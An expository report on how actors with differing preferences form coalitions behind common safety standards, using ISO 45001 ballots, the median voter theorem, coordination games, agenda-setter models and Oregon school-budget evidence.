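# How actors who disagree about safety rules form coalitions behind a common standard

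## What a shared standard is, and what it means to support one

A safety standard is a rule that several actors adopt in common to limit some danger, such as injuries at work or crashes by self-driving cars. The actors may be firms, states or campaign groups. They rarely agree on how strict the rule should be, but they often support a single text that few or none of them would have written alone. Economists and political scientists explain this with three theories. Voting theory studies how ballots turn many rankings into one decision, bargaining theory studies agreements that need the parties' consent, and the theory of self-enforcing agreements studies pacts that hold even though no authority can force anyone to join or stay.

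### A draft that most members backed and that still failed

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that national standards bodies negotiate in committees and then vote on. In May 2016, those bodies voted on a draft of ISO 45001, a standard for how organisations manage health and safety at work. The draft failed even though most of them voted for it. *Negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard*, published by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains why. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members, which are the national bodies that take part in the committee responsible for the text, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. The draft met the first requirement, with 71% of 56 participating members in favour, but 28% of all votes were against, including those of France, Germany,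 Italy, Australia, Canada and the United States. With 58 bodies entitled to vote, 28% is about 16 votes and the limit was about 14, so the draft would have passed with about two fewer votes against.

ISO/IEC (2026), the rulebook that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), keeps both numerical tests. ISO (2026) told its members that this edition would take effect on 5 October 2026. Under the rulebook, a national body cannot make a yes vote conditional on later changes. If it finds a draft unacceptable, it must vote no and give technical reasons. A body may have views on dozens of clauses, but at the ballot it can choose only between the draft and whatever follows from rejecting it.

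After the negative vote on the draft of ISO 45001 in 2016, the committee decided to put a second draft to the vote and set up a group of 11 experts to propose what to do with some 3,000 comments, according to EUROGIP's *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard*. The second ballot ran from 19 May to 13 July 2017, according to *ISO 45001 ballot for 2nd draft (DIS) has commenced*, a notice from the certification company DNV. ISO published the finished standard in 2018.

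### The terms

*ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Treaty clauses and pledges among companies raise the same problem of agreement, so this report uses "standard" for any safety rule that several actors adopt in common. Reducing each standard to a single number, its strictness on a scale from 0 to 100, makes standards easier to compare.

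An actor's *ideal point* is the level of strictness it would choose if it could decide alone. The *fallback* is what holds if no new standard passes. This is often the present rule, but sometimes each actor follows its own rule. The fallback can be hard to work out when a failed vote has several possible outcomes. After a failed ISO ballot, for example, the committee may circulate a revised draft, return to an earlier drafting stage, try to issue the text as a Technical Specification (a document short of a full standard) or cancel the project. In 2016, EUROGIP thought a second ballot was foreseeable because more than 66% of the votes had been positive. A body that voted no could therefore reasonably expect another draft.

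An actor's preferences are *single-peaked* if it likes a standard less the further the standard lies from its ideal point in either direction. For example, an actor whose ideal point is 30 prefers 40 to 50, and 20 to 10. Some preferences don't have this shape. A firm might prefer either a strict rule or no rule to a moderate one, because it thinks a moderate rule would cost money and prevent few accidents.

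A *coalition* is a set of actors who back the same standard, for whatever reasons. The decision rule determines how large a coalition must be to get its standard adopted. A *majority rule* requires more than half of the votes, and a *supermajority rule* requires a higher share, such as two-thirds. Under a *consensus rule*, any member, or any substantial minority, can block. Supermajority and consensus rules differ only by degree, because raising the required share shrinks the minority that can block. For example, ISO's limit on negative votes lets a little over a quarter of the voters stop a draft that the rest support.

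ISO uses the word "consensus" more loosely. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leadership judges whether the members have reached it. Opponents have a right to be heard, but their opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and if consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can move a draft forward. So a minority at ISO has less formal power to block a draft while the committee is seeking consensus than it has later, when members' votes are counted.

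### Five actors and the median

Suppose five actors, A to E, must settle on one level of strictness. The current rule sets it at 20. Each actor's loss is the distance between the standard and that actor's ideal point, so each prefers the standard that gives it the smaller loss.

| Actor | Ideal point | Loss at 20 (present rule) | Loss at 40 | Loss at 55 | Loss at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 80 |
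| B | 30 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 50 | 35 | 0 |

C is the *median member*, with two ideal points below C's and two above. C's ideal point, 40, beats every other level in a vote between two levels. C, D and E prefer 40 to any lower level because it is closer to their ideal points, and A, B and C prefer it to any higher level for the same reason. Against the present rule of 20, it wins by three votes to one. B is indifferent because B's ideal point, 30, is exactly halfway between 20 and 40.

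The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), a set of lecture slides on Black's paper, reconstructs the argument. Suppose the number of members, n, is odd and all preferences are single-peaked. The median member and everyone above it are a majority of at least (n+1)/2, and all of them like the median ideal point at least as much as anything lower. Likewise, the median member and everyone below it form a majority against anything higher. Only the order of the ideal points matters. If E's ideal point moved from 90 to 100, or if E came to care ten times as much about every point of strictness, 40 would still win. With an even number of members, the two middle ideal points can tie, and a chair then has to decide.

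An unbeatable standard need not be popular. When the rule moves from 20 to 40, C, D and E each gain 20, B gains nothing and A loses 20. The standard of 40 also doesn't stay unbeatable if the decision rule changes. Under unanimity, A blocks every rise above 20 and the other four block every cut below it, so the present rule stays. If four of the five votes are needed, B, C, D and E will agree to any level between 20 and 40, but B has no reason to support 40 itself. Under ISO's two tests, the result would depend on B, the one actor that neither gains nor loses from the move to 40. The proposal fails if B votes no, but it passes if B abstains, because ISO leaves abstentions out of the count and three of the remaining four votes are then in favour and exactly a quarter are against, which is just enough.

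Black's theorem rests on assumptions that real negotiations often break. He thought it reasonable to assume that a member facing two motions "votes in accordance with his valuation". He also did not consider where proposals come from, writing "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" (quoted in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). That omission matters in the example because an actor who controls the proposals could offer only 55 and 20. C, D and E would then vote for 55, and the group would never vote on 40.

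The theorem also requires all the options to lie on one line. Black expected this for numerical questions, and Vlek cites his example of the legal school-leaving age. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that when options differ in more than one respect, there may be none that beats all others by simple majority. They prove that, under certain conditions, the mean voter's ideal point is unbeatable if a challenger needs a 64% majority. Options for a safety standard often differ in several ways. The main changes DNV lists between the two drafts of ISO 45001 include closer alignment with ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and better definitions of key terms, neither of which is a matter of strictness. A single scale suits a dispute over an exposure limit or a test threshold much better than a dispute over how to organise a document.

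### Second choices and strategic support

Suppose E votes for a standard of 55 even though its ideal point is 90. Whether E is voting sincerely depends on what else is on the ballot.

If the ballot offers only 55 and the present rule of 20, E loses 35 under 55 and 70 under 20, so it votes for 55. This is *sincere support*, which means backing the option one likes best among those up for decision. E's support is sincere even though it would have written a stricter rule, because no stricter rule was on the ballot.

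Now suppose the ballot offers 20, 55 and 90, and each voter has one vote. The option with the most votes wins, and the present rule stands if there is a tie. If everyone votes for the option they like best, A and B choose 20, C and D choose 55, and E chooses 90. Because 20 and 55 tie, the present rule stands and E loses 70. If E switches to 55, it breaks the tie and cuts its loss to 35. E's switch is an example of *strategic support*, which means backing an option despite preferring another on the same ballot, because of how the vote affects the final result.

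Israel's 1999 election for prime minister involved both strategic and sincere support for the same candidate. *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* describes voters who liked Yitzhak Mordechai best, Ehud Barak second and Benjamin Netanyahu least. As it became clear that Mordechai could not win, many of them moved to Barak to avoid wasting their votes. That move was strategic while Mordechai was still a candidate. After he withdrew, the same voters could sincerely choose Barak over Netanyahu, even though their ranking of the three men had not changed.

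This definition of strategic support follows a common usage in voting theory. Wolitzky (2009), in *Fully sincere voting*, describes a fully sincere voting rule as one that never rewards a vote for "a less-preferred alternative over a more-preferred one". Strategic support is narrower than manipulation in general. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, examines three ways committee members can manipulate a result: adding or removing options, changing the order of the votes, and distorting their own preferences when they vote. Only the third counts as strategic support, and some voting rules leave members nothing to gain from it.

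Some theorists reject the distinction, or the disapproval that often comes with it. Buchanan and Yoon (2006), in *All voting is strategic*, argue that every vote involves a forecast of what others will do, because a voter chooses only a ballot and the outcome also depends on everyone else's. They are right that a ballot is poor evidence of a ranking. But sincere voters can make forecasts too. E may calculate carefully before the vote between 55 and 20 and still mark the option it likes better. Van Hees (2006) argues instead that people can manipulate a vote without being insincere, and concludes that democrats should not worry about manipulation. One can accept that and keep the definition, which describes how a vote relates to a ranking and implies no blame.

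The harder problem is identifying sincere votes in practice. In 2016, a national body might have preferred the draft of ISO 45001 to no standard, and a revised draft to both. Its sincere vote would have been yes if it expected rejection to end the project, but no if it expected another round of drafting. An observer therefore cannot tell which votes were sincere from the vote count alone, without knowing what members expected to follow a rejection.

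### Votes, signatures, endorsements and compliance

An actor can support a standard by voting for it, signing it, endorsing it publicly or complying with it, and may do some of these without the others. ISO's procedure for starting new work counts votes and commitments to help separately. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve a proposal, and at least four of them, or five in a committee of 17 or more, must commit experts to the drafting. If enough members approve but too few commit experts, the proposer can ask for a further four-week ballot to collect commitments.

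A vote for an ISO standard also doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. Unless a law or contract requires the standard, employers can choose whether to use it, however their country voted. A German employer, for example, can adopt ISO 45001 even though Germany's national body voted against the 2016 draft.

International regulations can tie votes to duties more closely, but the same text can carry different duties under different agreements. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show, among other things, that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. The forum passed identical texts in two votes, under two older agreements with different members. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving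 cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, and they approved the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Therefore, only a yes vote under the 1958 agreement opened the voter's market to vehicles that other countries had approved.

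China's position also shows that a country can support a common standard while preparing rules at home that go beyond it. *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, credits China with leading the drafting of the regulation's core contents. According to the report, China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the global text and add more detailed technical requirements.

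An actor can give one of these forms of support without the others, because they demand different amounts and reach different people. A vote takes little effort and changes the result only when the count is close. A signature attaches a name to a text, but how much it binds the signatory depends on the wording and, for many treaties, on later ratification. An endorsement is aimed at customers, voters or allies, and the actor may privately want something else. Compliance costs money every year, and outsiders often cannot see it without an inspection. In the five-actor example, E could endorse 40 in public while running its own operations at 90. A could vote against 40, lose, and then comply because its largest customers write the standard into their contracts. Or A could stay at 20. The losses in the table assume that all five actors apply whatever standard passes, so if A does not, C, D and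 E gain less from winning the vote than the table shows.

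## Why actors who disagree still want one standard

An actor may dislike a common standard and still prefer it to having each actor follow its own rule. Early in the twentieth century, a fire destroyed much of Baltimore while crews from Washington, Philadelphia and New York largely stood by, because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) uses the fire to illustrate the value of a shared specification. Many hose couplings would have worked if every city had used the same one. But each city had reason to prefer its own design, because switching would have meant paying for new equipment.

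Regulators face the same problem when their rules differ. Büthe and Mattli reported in 2010 that American and European road-safety agencies still used different crash-test dummies, although both had joined a 2004 agreement on a common side-impact dummy. Car and airbag makers therefore had to go through at least two sets of tests.

### Two regulators and two standards

Game theorists study this problem with a simple game. Two regulators simultaneously choose standard X or Y. Both want their rules to match, but Regulator 1 prefers X and Regulator 2 prefers Y. Textbooks long called this game the "battle of the sexes", after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Farrell (2024) notes in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* that the name has fallen out of common use, and calls the game a mixed-motive coordination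 game. The payoffs below, with Regulator 1's first, come from *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma* (McAdams, 2008).

| | Regulator 2 adopts X | Regulator 2 adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator 1 adopts X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Regulator 1 adopts Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by switching alone. This game has two *pure* equilibria, in which both players choose with certainty: both adopt X, or both adopt Y. If both have adopted X, Regulator 2 gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to Y. It therefore stays with X, even though it would prefer that both adopt Y.

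There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each regulator chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let q be the probability that Regulator 2 insists on Y. Regulator 1 then expects 3(1 − q) from X and q from Y. It will choose at random only if these payoffs are equal, so q = 3/4. By the same reasoning, Regulator 1 insists on X with probability 3/4. The regulators match on X with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and on Y with the same probability, so they fail to match with probability 5/8. Each expects a payoff of 3/4, less than the 1 it would get by accepting the other's standard.

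The probability of failure depends on how much the regulators care about which standard wins. If each regulator values a match on its own preferred standard at a and a match on the other's at b, the probability is (a² + b²)/(a + b)². This is one half when a and b are equal, and it approaches 1 as a becomes much larger than b.

Although real regulators do not choose at random, the mixed equilibrium is a useful guide to what happens when neither can predict the other's choice. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, cites an argument by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that if nothing distinguishes the players, only an equilibrium that treats them alike is plausible. Each pure equilibrium favours one regulator, so the two need some way to know which will give way. They can usually talk first, which should make failure to coordinate much rarer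 than five in eight, although talks can drag on while each waits for the other to concede.

### Cheating and trust

Many discussions of cooperation start from a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. McAdams found more than 3,000 law review publications that mentioned it, compared with 75 that mentioned the battle of the sexes. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already criticised treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only model of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can easily see what to agree on, but each gains by cheating. In another game, the stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating on a partner who cooperates, but cooperating is risky for a player who doubts the partner. The table gives one player's payoffs in McAdams's version of each game. The negative numbers are years in prison.

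| What the players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 4 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | −3 | 3 |
| Only this player cooperates | −5 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (0 instead of −1, or −3 instead of −5). Both players therefore refuse and get −3, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate should also cooperate. But refusing guarantees a payoff of 3, so cooperating is worth the risk only if the other player is more than 75% likely to cooperate.

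Safety rules that make equipment or approvals compatible resemble a coordination game. Once two countries accept the same crash-test dummy, neither gains by secretly returning to its own. But countries can still disagree severely over which design to adopt. A common electrical plug, for example, would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries, according to Büthe and Mattli. A country whose design won would avoid most of that cost.

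A rule resembles the prisoner's dilemma when compliance is costly and most of the benefit goes to others. If two chemical firms on the same river promise to limit their discharges, each can save money by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. Agreeing on a common text does not remove this temptation to free-ride. A rule resembles the stag hunt when it protects people only if others comply too. Suppose a warning radio lets two vehicles detect each other only when both carry it. A manufacturer that expects its rivals to fit the radio will want to do the same, but one that doubts they will do so will leave it out to save money.

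A single standard can involve more than one of these games. Governments that want to trade may face a coordination game when they choose an exposure limit for a factory chemical, while the factories face a prisoner's dilemma when they decide whether to obey it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes how earlier scholars used the choice of telecommunications standards as an example of the easier kind of cooperation and thought that prisoner's dilemmas were harder and more common. Compatibility standards are easier in that they need little policing, but agreeing on which one to adopt can still be hard.

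### Five actors and the benefit of joining

So far in the five-actor example, the fallback has been an existing rule of 20 that applies to everyone. Suppose instead that without a common standard, each actor keeps its own ideal rule and gets 0. An actor that joins a common standard gets 30 minus the distance between the standard and its ideal rule, and an actor that stays out still gets 0. The 30 could be the value of selling in other members' markets without further tests, as members of the 1958 vehicle agreement can.

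| Actor | Ideal point | Value of joining at 40 | Value of joining at 50 | Value of joining at 60 | Value at 50 if the benefit is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 90 | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

If actors join any standard that doesn't leave them worse off, A, B, C and D will join a standard of 40, and B, C, D and E will join a standard of 60. No other level attracts four members. A compromise at 50 attracts fewer because A and E both stay out. B and C gain more at 40 and D gains more at 60, so these three face the same conflict as the two regulators. A and E get 0 at both levels.

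No level is acceptable to all five, because A will accept nothing above 40 and E nothing below 60. Each extra point of benefit raises A's limit by one and lowers E's by one. The two limits meet at 50 when the benefit reaches 40, which is half the distance between the most lenient and the strictest ideal points. If the benefit rises to 50, all five will accept any level from 40 to 60, but they will still disagree about how strict the standard should be. Within that range, A, B and C will want 40, while D and E will want 60.

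The example assumes that the benefit stays the same however many actors join. In practice, a standard is often worth more when more trading partners use it, so one that gains an early lead can become hard to displace. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) accepts that two-player games are too simple to describe real standard-setting. It cites Snidal's finding that extra players hinder coordination much less than they hinder cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

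### Who gets the standard they prefer

The coordination game has more than one equilibrium, so the payoffs alone do not determine which standard wins. McAdams argues that history and culture can affect the result directly. If both regulators expect Regulator 1 to get its way, perhaps because it did last time, Regulator 2 does best to adopt the standard Regulator 1 prefers.

The order of moves can also decide the outcome. If Regulator 1 adopts X first and cannot easily reverse its choice, Regulator 2 will follow, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* applies this reasoning to AI developers who need to make their systems compatible to prevent destructive conflicts between those systems. If one developer is clearly ahead, it can choose first and the others can adapt. In a close race, each may commit before seeing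 what the others have chosen. Repeated rounds do not guarantee agreement either, because a developer may accept a mismatch now in the hope that its rival will give way later. The paper presents this as a toy model and adds that developers may find agreement easier while they still don't know which arrangement would favour them.

Morrow finds that a leader can always solve a coordination problem by choosing for everyone, since the others then have an immediate interest in following. This works less well when members also have private information about which standard is better. In his model, followers withhold what they know because the leader could use it against them. An arrangement that settles whose preference wins may therefore be a poor way to find out which standard works best.

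In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner (1991) argues that the outcome depends mainly on the relative power of states. He compares four areas of international communications. In broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. They created no common rules, and the stronger states did what they pleased. In telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, power was more evenly spread and states did create common rules. There was little conflict over frequencies before the 1970s or telecommunications before the 1980s, when states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for all of them. New technologies then changed states' interests and power, and disputes broke out over who should benefit.

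In Krasner's terms, these states were arguing about where to settle on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. He accepts that the common rules had value, since every state would have been worse off without them. A fair test of whether bargaining power decided a dispute needs a measure of power that does not depend on who won, because it is easy to assume afterward that the winner had more.

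Büthe and Mattli offer such a test by comparing the United States with Europe, which has similar political and economic resources by most measures. If national power decided international standards, American and European firms should do about equally well. The same should be true if technical experts simply found the best solution, as the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli had argued.

Büthe and Mattli expected European firms to do better than American ones because European standards bodies fit the structure of ISO and the IEC more closely. Each country has one member body in each organisation. Committees settle the scope of a standard early and don't return to a finished stage unless members reject the draft outright. Firms therefore need early news of a proposal and a national body that can present a single position. Most European countries have a single national standards body, organised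 much like ISO. In the United States, hundreds of independent bodies compete to write standards. These bodies earn money by selling their standards, and they share news of international proposals only with their own members.

European bodies have a further advantage. Mattli and Büthe describe a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN, the European standards organisation, under which CEN sometimes leads work on a text. If both organisations approve the text, it becomes an international standard without further technical discussion at ISO. But ISO leads in the vast majority of cases.

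The results below come from Büthe and Mattli, who surveyed standards managers and experts in 2001 and 2002 at firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They received 1,385 replies, a response rate of about 32%.

| Survey result | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be developed internationally | 87% | 95% |
| Think standards should be developed "first and foremost" internationally | 52% | 93% |
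| Know about a relevant new standard by the public enquiry stage | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body to get involved | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| How often first proposals differ from the firm's practice (1 = rarely, 5 = very often) | 2.42 | 2.06 |

Büthe and Mattli also estimated that American firms were 11.5 percentage points more likely than European firms to take part in drafting rarely or never, after controlling for differences such as exports, firm size and the cost of switching to the proposed standard. Both American and European firms seldom asked their governments for help.

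Drawing on the political scientist Jack Knight, Mattli and Büthe predicted that larger firms would be more likely to take part. They were surprised to find that, after controlling for other factors, larger firms were no more likely to do so. Farrell cites Knight's work on coordination games for the view that power shapes social rules more than most economists think.

The survey is good evidence that domestic organisation affects who takes part, but weaker evidence about who wins, because the researchers asked firms about their experiences and did not trace whose specifications were adopted in the final standards. A comparison between two equally powerful economies also cannot show how much power matters between unequal ones. Büthe and Mattli expect developing countries to play a much smaller role, since travel and experts' time cost money. Yet in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization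 of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a summary of their later book, they write that influence "is not a function of the economic power of states", which is a broader claim than a survey of five rich countries can support.

### When one actor needs agreement more than another

*International regulatory interaction*, a paper on how states coordinate regulation, challenges the usual assumption in the battle of the sexes game that both regulators want matching rules equally. It models how much each state values a common rule and finds that differences between states can turn the game into an asymmetric game or a deadlock.

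C and D can illustrate all three possibilities. Their ideal points, 40 and 70, are 30 apart. Suppose those are the only two standards on offer, and C and D may benefit by different amounts from matching. As before, if they adopt the same standard, each gets its benefit minus the distance between its ideal point and that standard. If each keeps its own rule, both get 0.

| Benefit to C | Benefit to D | Result |
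|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | Each gets 40 from its own standard and 10 from the other's, so both would accept either |
| 40 | 20 | D would lose 10 at a standard of 40 and refuses it; C gains 10 at 70 and accepts it |
| 20 | 20 | Each would lose 10 under the other's standard, so they keep separate rules |

In the second case, D gets its way because it needs agreement less. In the third, the deadlock would end if the two could compromise on a standard of 55, which would gain each of them 5. Negotiators can usually find a middle value for an exposure limit, but they can't always find a compromise between designs. Büthe and Mattli report that engineers have found no safe plug that fits more than a few countries' sockets.

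The objection also complicates Krasner's account, because some of what looks like power may be a low need for agreement. A country with a large home market loses less by keeping its own rule. A country's need for agreement can change even if its preferred standard does not. Büthe and Mattli argue that American firms had to adopt international standards or lose access to fast-growing markets, because developing countries such as India and Brazil increasingly used those standards in regulation. World Trade Organization rules also oblige members to base regulations that affect market access on international standards whenever possible.

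Some actors gain from having no common standard. In 1986, Japan's Consumer Product Safety Association adopted a ski safety standard that no foreign manufacturer met. Japan's young ski industry had requested it, and the official reason was that Japanese snow was different. A common standard would have exposed the Japanese ski makers to more competition, so they would probably have lost by joining one. According to Büthe and Mattli, the American and European governments opened a trade dispute that led to the standard's withdrawal, but by then the season for selling skis was effectively over.

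## When a standard you do not prefer is worth supporting

The Japanese ski makers could reject a common standard because they did better without one. An actor that does badly without one may have good reason to support a standard far from its ideal point. An actor's *acceptance range* is the set of standards it likes at least as much as the fallback.

In the five-actor example, an actor's loss depends only on how far the standard is from its ideal point. An actor with ideal point i will therefore accept any standard between the fallback s and 2i − s, the point equally far away on the other side of i. C's ideal point is 40 and the fallback is the present rule of 20, so C will accept anything from 20 to 60. D and E will accept any increase, because their upper limits lie beyond the top of the scale.

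| Actor | Ideal point | Acceptance range if the present rule is 20 | Acceptance range if the present rule is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| B | 30 | 20 to 40 | 0 to 60 |
| C | 40 | 20 to 60 | 0 to 80 |
| D | 70 | 20 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| E | 90 | 20 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

B and C will accept stricter standards when the present rule is 0 than when it is 20, because they lose more by keeping a rule of 0. A will accept the same range of standards in both cases, but only because 0 and 20 are equally far from A's preferred standard of 10.

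### The power to make the only proposal

Black's theorem does not specify who makes the proposals. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote in which one actor, the *agenda setter*, makes the only proposal. An official proposes a public budget, and voters either approve it or get a fallback that the law fixes in advance. The official wants the largest possible budget and knows the voters' preferences. Indifferent voters vote yes, so the official proposes the largest budget that at least half of the voters will accept. A setter with an ideal point of its own would not propose a budget above that point.

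Suppose E makes one proposal to the other four. Under a simple majority, E needs two more votes, and D's and C's are the easiest to win. C's limit is 60, so E proposes 60. If the rule requires four votes in total, E also needs B's vote. B's limit is 40, so E proposes 40. Under unanimity, E needs A's vote too, and A's limit is 20, so E proposes 20.

| Votes needed | Result if the present rule is 20 | Result if the present rule is 0 |
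|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 60 | 80 |
| Four of five | 40 | 60 |
| All five | 20 (no change) | 20 |

C casts the deciding vote for 60 and gains nothing from it, since C loses 20 under either rule. If C could haggle with E over the gain, as the parties do in John Nash's model of bargaining, it could expect a share. But C has only two options, so it can do no better than vote for the one it likes at least as much. (Ballots with several stages can reward other tactics.)

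A worse fallback helps E because refusing E's proposal then leaves C worse off. When the present rule falls from 20 to 0, the highest rule C will accept rises from 60 to 80, and E can raise its proposal by the full 20. When the present rule is already 40 or higher, a majority will reject any rise, so E gains nothing. Romer and Rosenthal prove that lowering a fallback that is below the median ideal point never lowers the budget voters approve and can raise it. If proposals competed freely, C's ideal point, 40, would win whatever the fallback was.

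A, B and C can therefore gain when E becomes more powerful. If the present rule is 0 and E gains the power to impose 20 without a vote, E can no longer threaten the others with a rule of 0, so the final standard falls from 80 to 60, which is better for A, B and C. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that "zero-base" budgeting, which would periodically require government programmes to justify their whole budget afresh, would restrain spending. An agency that controls the proposals could gain from a fallback of zero if most legislators can't accept closing the programme.

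A worse fallback would also increase E's risk. If E misjudges C and proposes 85 when the present rule is 0, the vote fails and E loses 90. The model assumes the setter knows everyone's preferences, so it rules out such mistakes. It also allows E only one proposal. If C expected E to return with a proposal of 45 after a defeat, C would benefit from rejecting 60.

### Evidence from school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test the model on school budgets in Oregon. School districts there needed voter approval only to spend above a legal limit. The limit depended on a base from 1916, so it differed widely between districts for reasons that current officials did not control.

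*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) analysed budget votes in 111 Oregon school districts for the 1971–72 school year, controlling for income, the tax cost to households and pupils per family. It estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts whose fallback was just below this amount proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts just above it. The threat of closure was real, since some Oregon districts had closed their schools for months after failed votes.

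The result fits the agenda-setter model near the threshold. Above it, however, a fallback 10% higher was associated with a proposal about 2% higher, while the simple model predicts a lower one. Ladha and colleagues note that when turnout is uncertain, theory no longer predicts a clear direction. Their evidence therefore gives stronger support to the idea that setters can exploit a disastrous fallback than to the idea that every small worsening of the fallback helps them.

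They also found that voters behaved as if state aid to schools did not exist. The aid averaged about $229 per pupil, enough on its own to lift nearly every district above the threshold. So voters seem to have acted on the fallback they believed in, which was worse than the real one. The same could happen with a safety standard if members wrongly think rejecting a draft will end the project.

Oregon allowed repeat votes, so the data also show what happened after voters rejected a budget. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) modelled such sequences and implied that setters would lower their proposals each time. But 19 of the 42 districts that lost the first vote proposed the same budget again or a slightly larger one, and only ten cut it by more than 2%.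 Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rose among supporters, and that some opponents changed their votes as closure came nearer.

Oregon later changed the fallback. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost a vote could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" made it much harder for setters to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, because the law changed the fallback but kept the system of voting on budgets. The setter of a safety standard usually has less power than an Oregon school board had, because committee members can propose amendments and ask for another draft, as they did with ISO 45001.

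### Accepting a modest standard or waiting for a strict one

Now suppose C makes the proposal and offers 40, and adoption takes four votes of five. A will vote no, so 40 passes only if E votes yes. (If the others could pass 40 without E, its refusal would change nothing.)

If E accepts, the standard stays at 40 permanently and E loses 50. If E refuses, it expects the group to adopt 70 later with probability p, and otherwise to stay at 20. E loses 20 at 70 and 70 at 20, so its expected loss from refusing is 20p + 70(1 − p), or 70 − 50p. Refusing is therefore better for E only if p is greater than 0.4. If E minded large losses more than in proportion to their size, p would have to be higher. For example, if losses grew with the square of the distance from E's preferred standard, p would have to be greater than about 0.53.

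This calculation assumes that the stricter standard takes effect immediately. Suppose the standard will matter for ten years and the rule stays at 20 while E waits. During each year of waiting, E loses 20 more than it would have lost under 40. Refusing is better for E only if p exceeds 0.4 divided by the share of the ten years that remains after the wait. *Discounting*, or giving later years less weight, shrinks that share and raises the threshold for p further. In the last column below, each year counts for 10% less than the year before.

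| Wait before 70 can arrive | Bar for p, no discounting | Bar for p, with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 2 years | 50% | 56% |
| 4 years | 67% | 85% |
| 5 years | 80% | Refusal never pays |

Severe harm under the weak rule also raises the chance of success E needs to justify holding out. If E's loss from staying at 20 were 90 instead of 70 because of accidents, E would need a 57% chance of getting a standard of 70, even without a wait.

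The analysis so far assumes that accepting 40 rules out anything stricter. But the group might tighten the standard later, perhaps because compliance costs less than B feared. Let r be the chance that 40 later becomes 70. Ignoring the wait, E's expected loss from accepting is 50 − 30r, and refusing is better only if p is greater than 0.4 + 0.6r. If accepting 40 leaves the chance of reaching 70 unchanged, r equals p and refusing is never better. Refusing is better for E only if accepting would make 70 much less likely. If p is 0.7, for example, accepting would have to lower the chance to below 0.5.

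People who agree about how strict a standard should be can still disagree about whether to support a weaker one. They may disagree about how long they would have to wait for a strict standard, or about whether adopting a weak one makes a strict one less likely.

### When today's standard becomes tomorrow's fallback

Accepting 40 can make 70 harder to reach because 40 becomes the fallback in the next vote. Under the four-vote rule, 70 needs the support of B and C. They would accept 70 over a present rule of 20 once both their ideal points had risen to 45, but over a present rule of 40 only once both had reached 55. If a serious accident moved both ideal points to 50 and E made the next proposal, E could get 80 with a present rule of 20, but only 60 with a present rule of 40.

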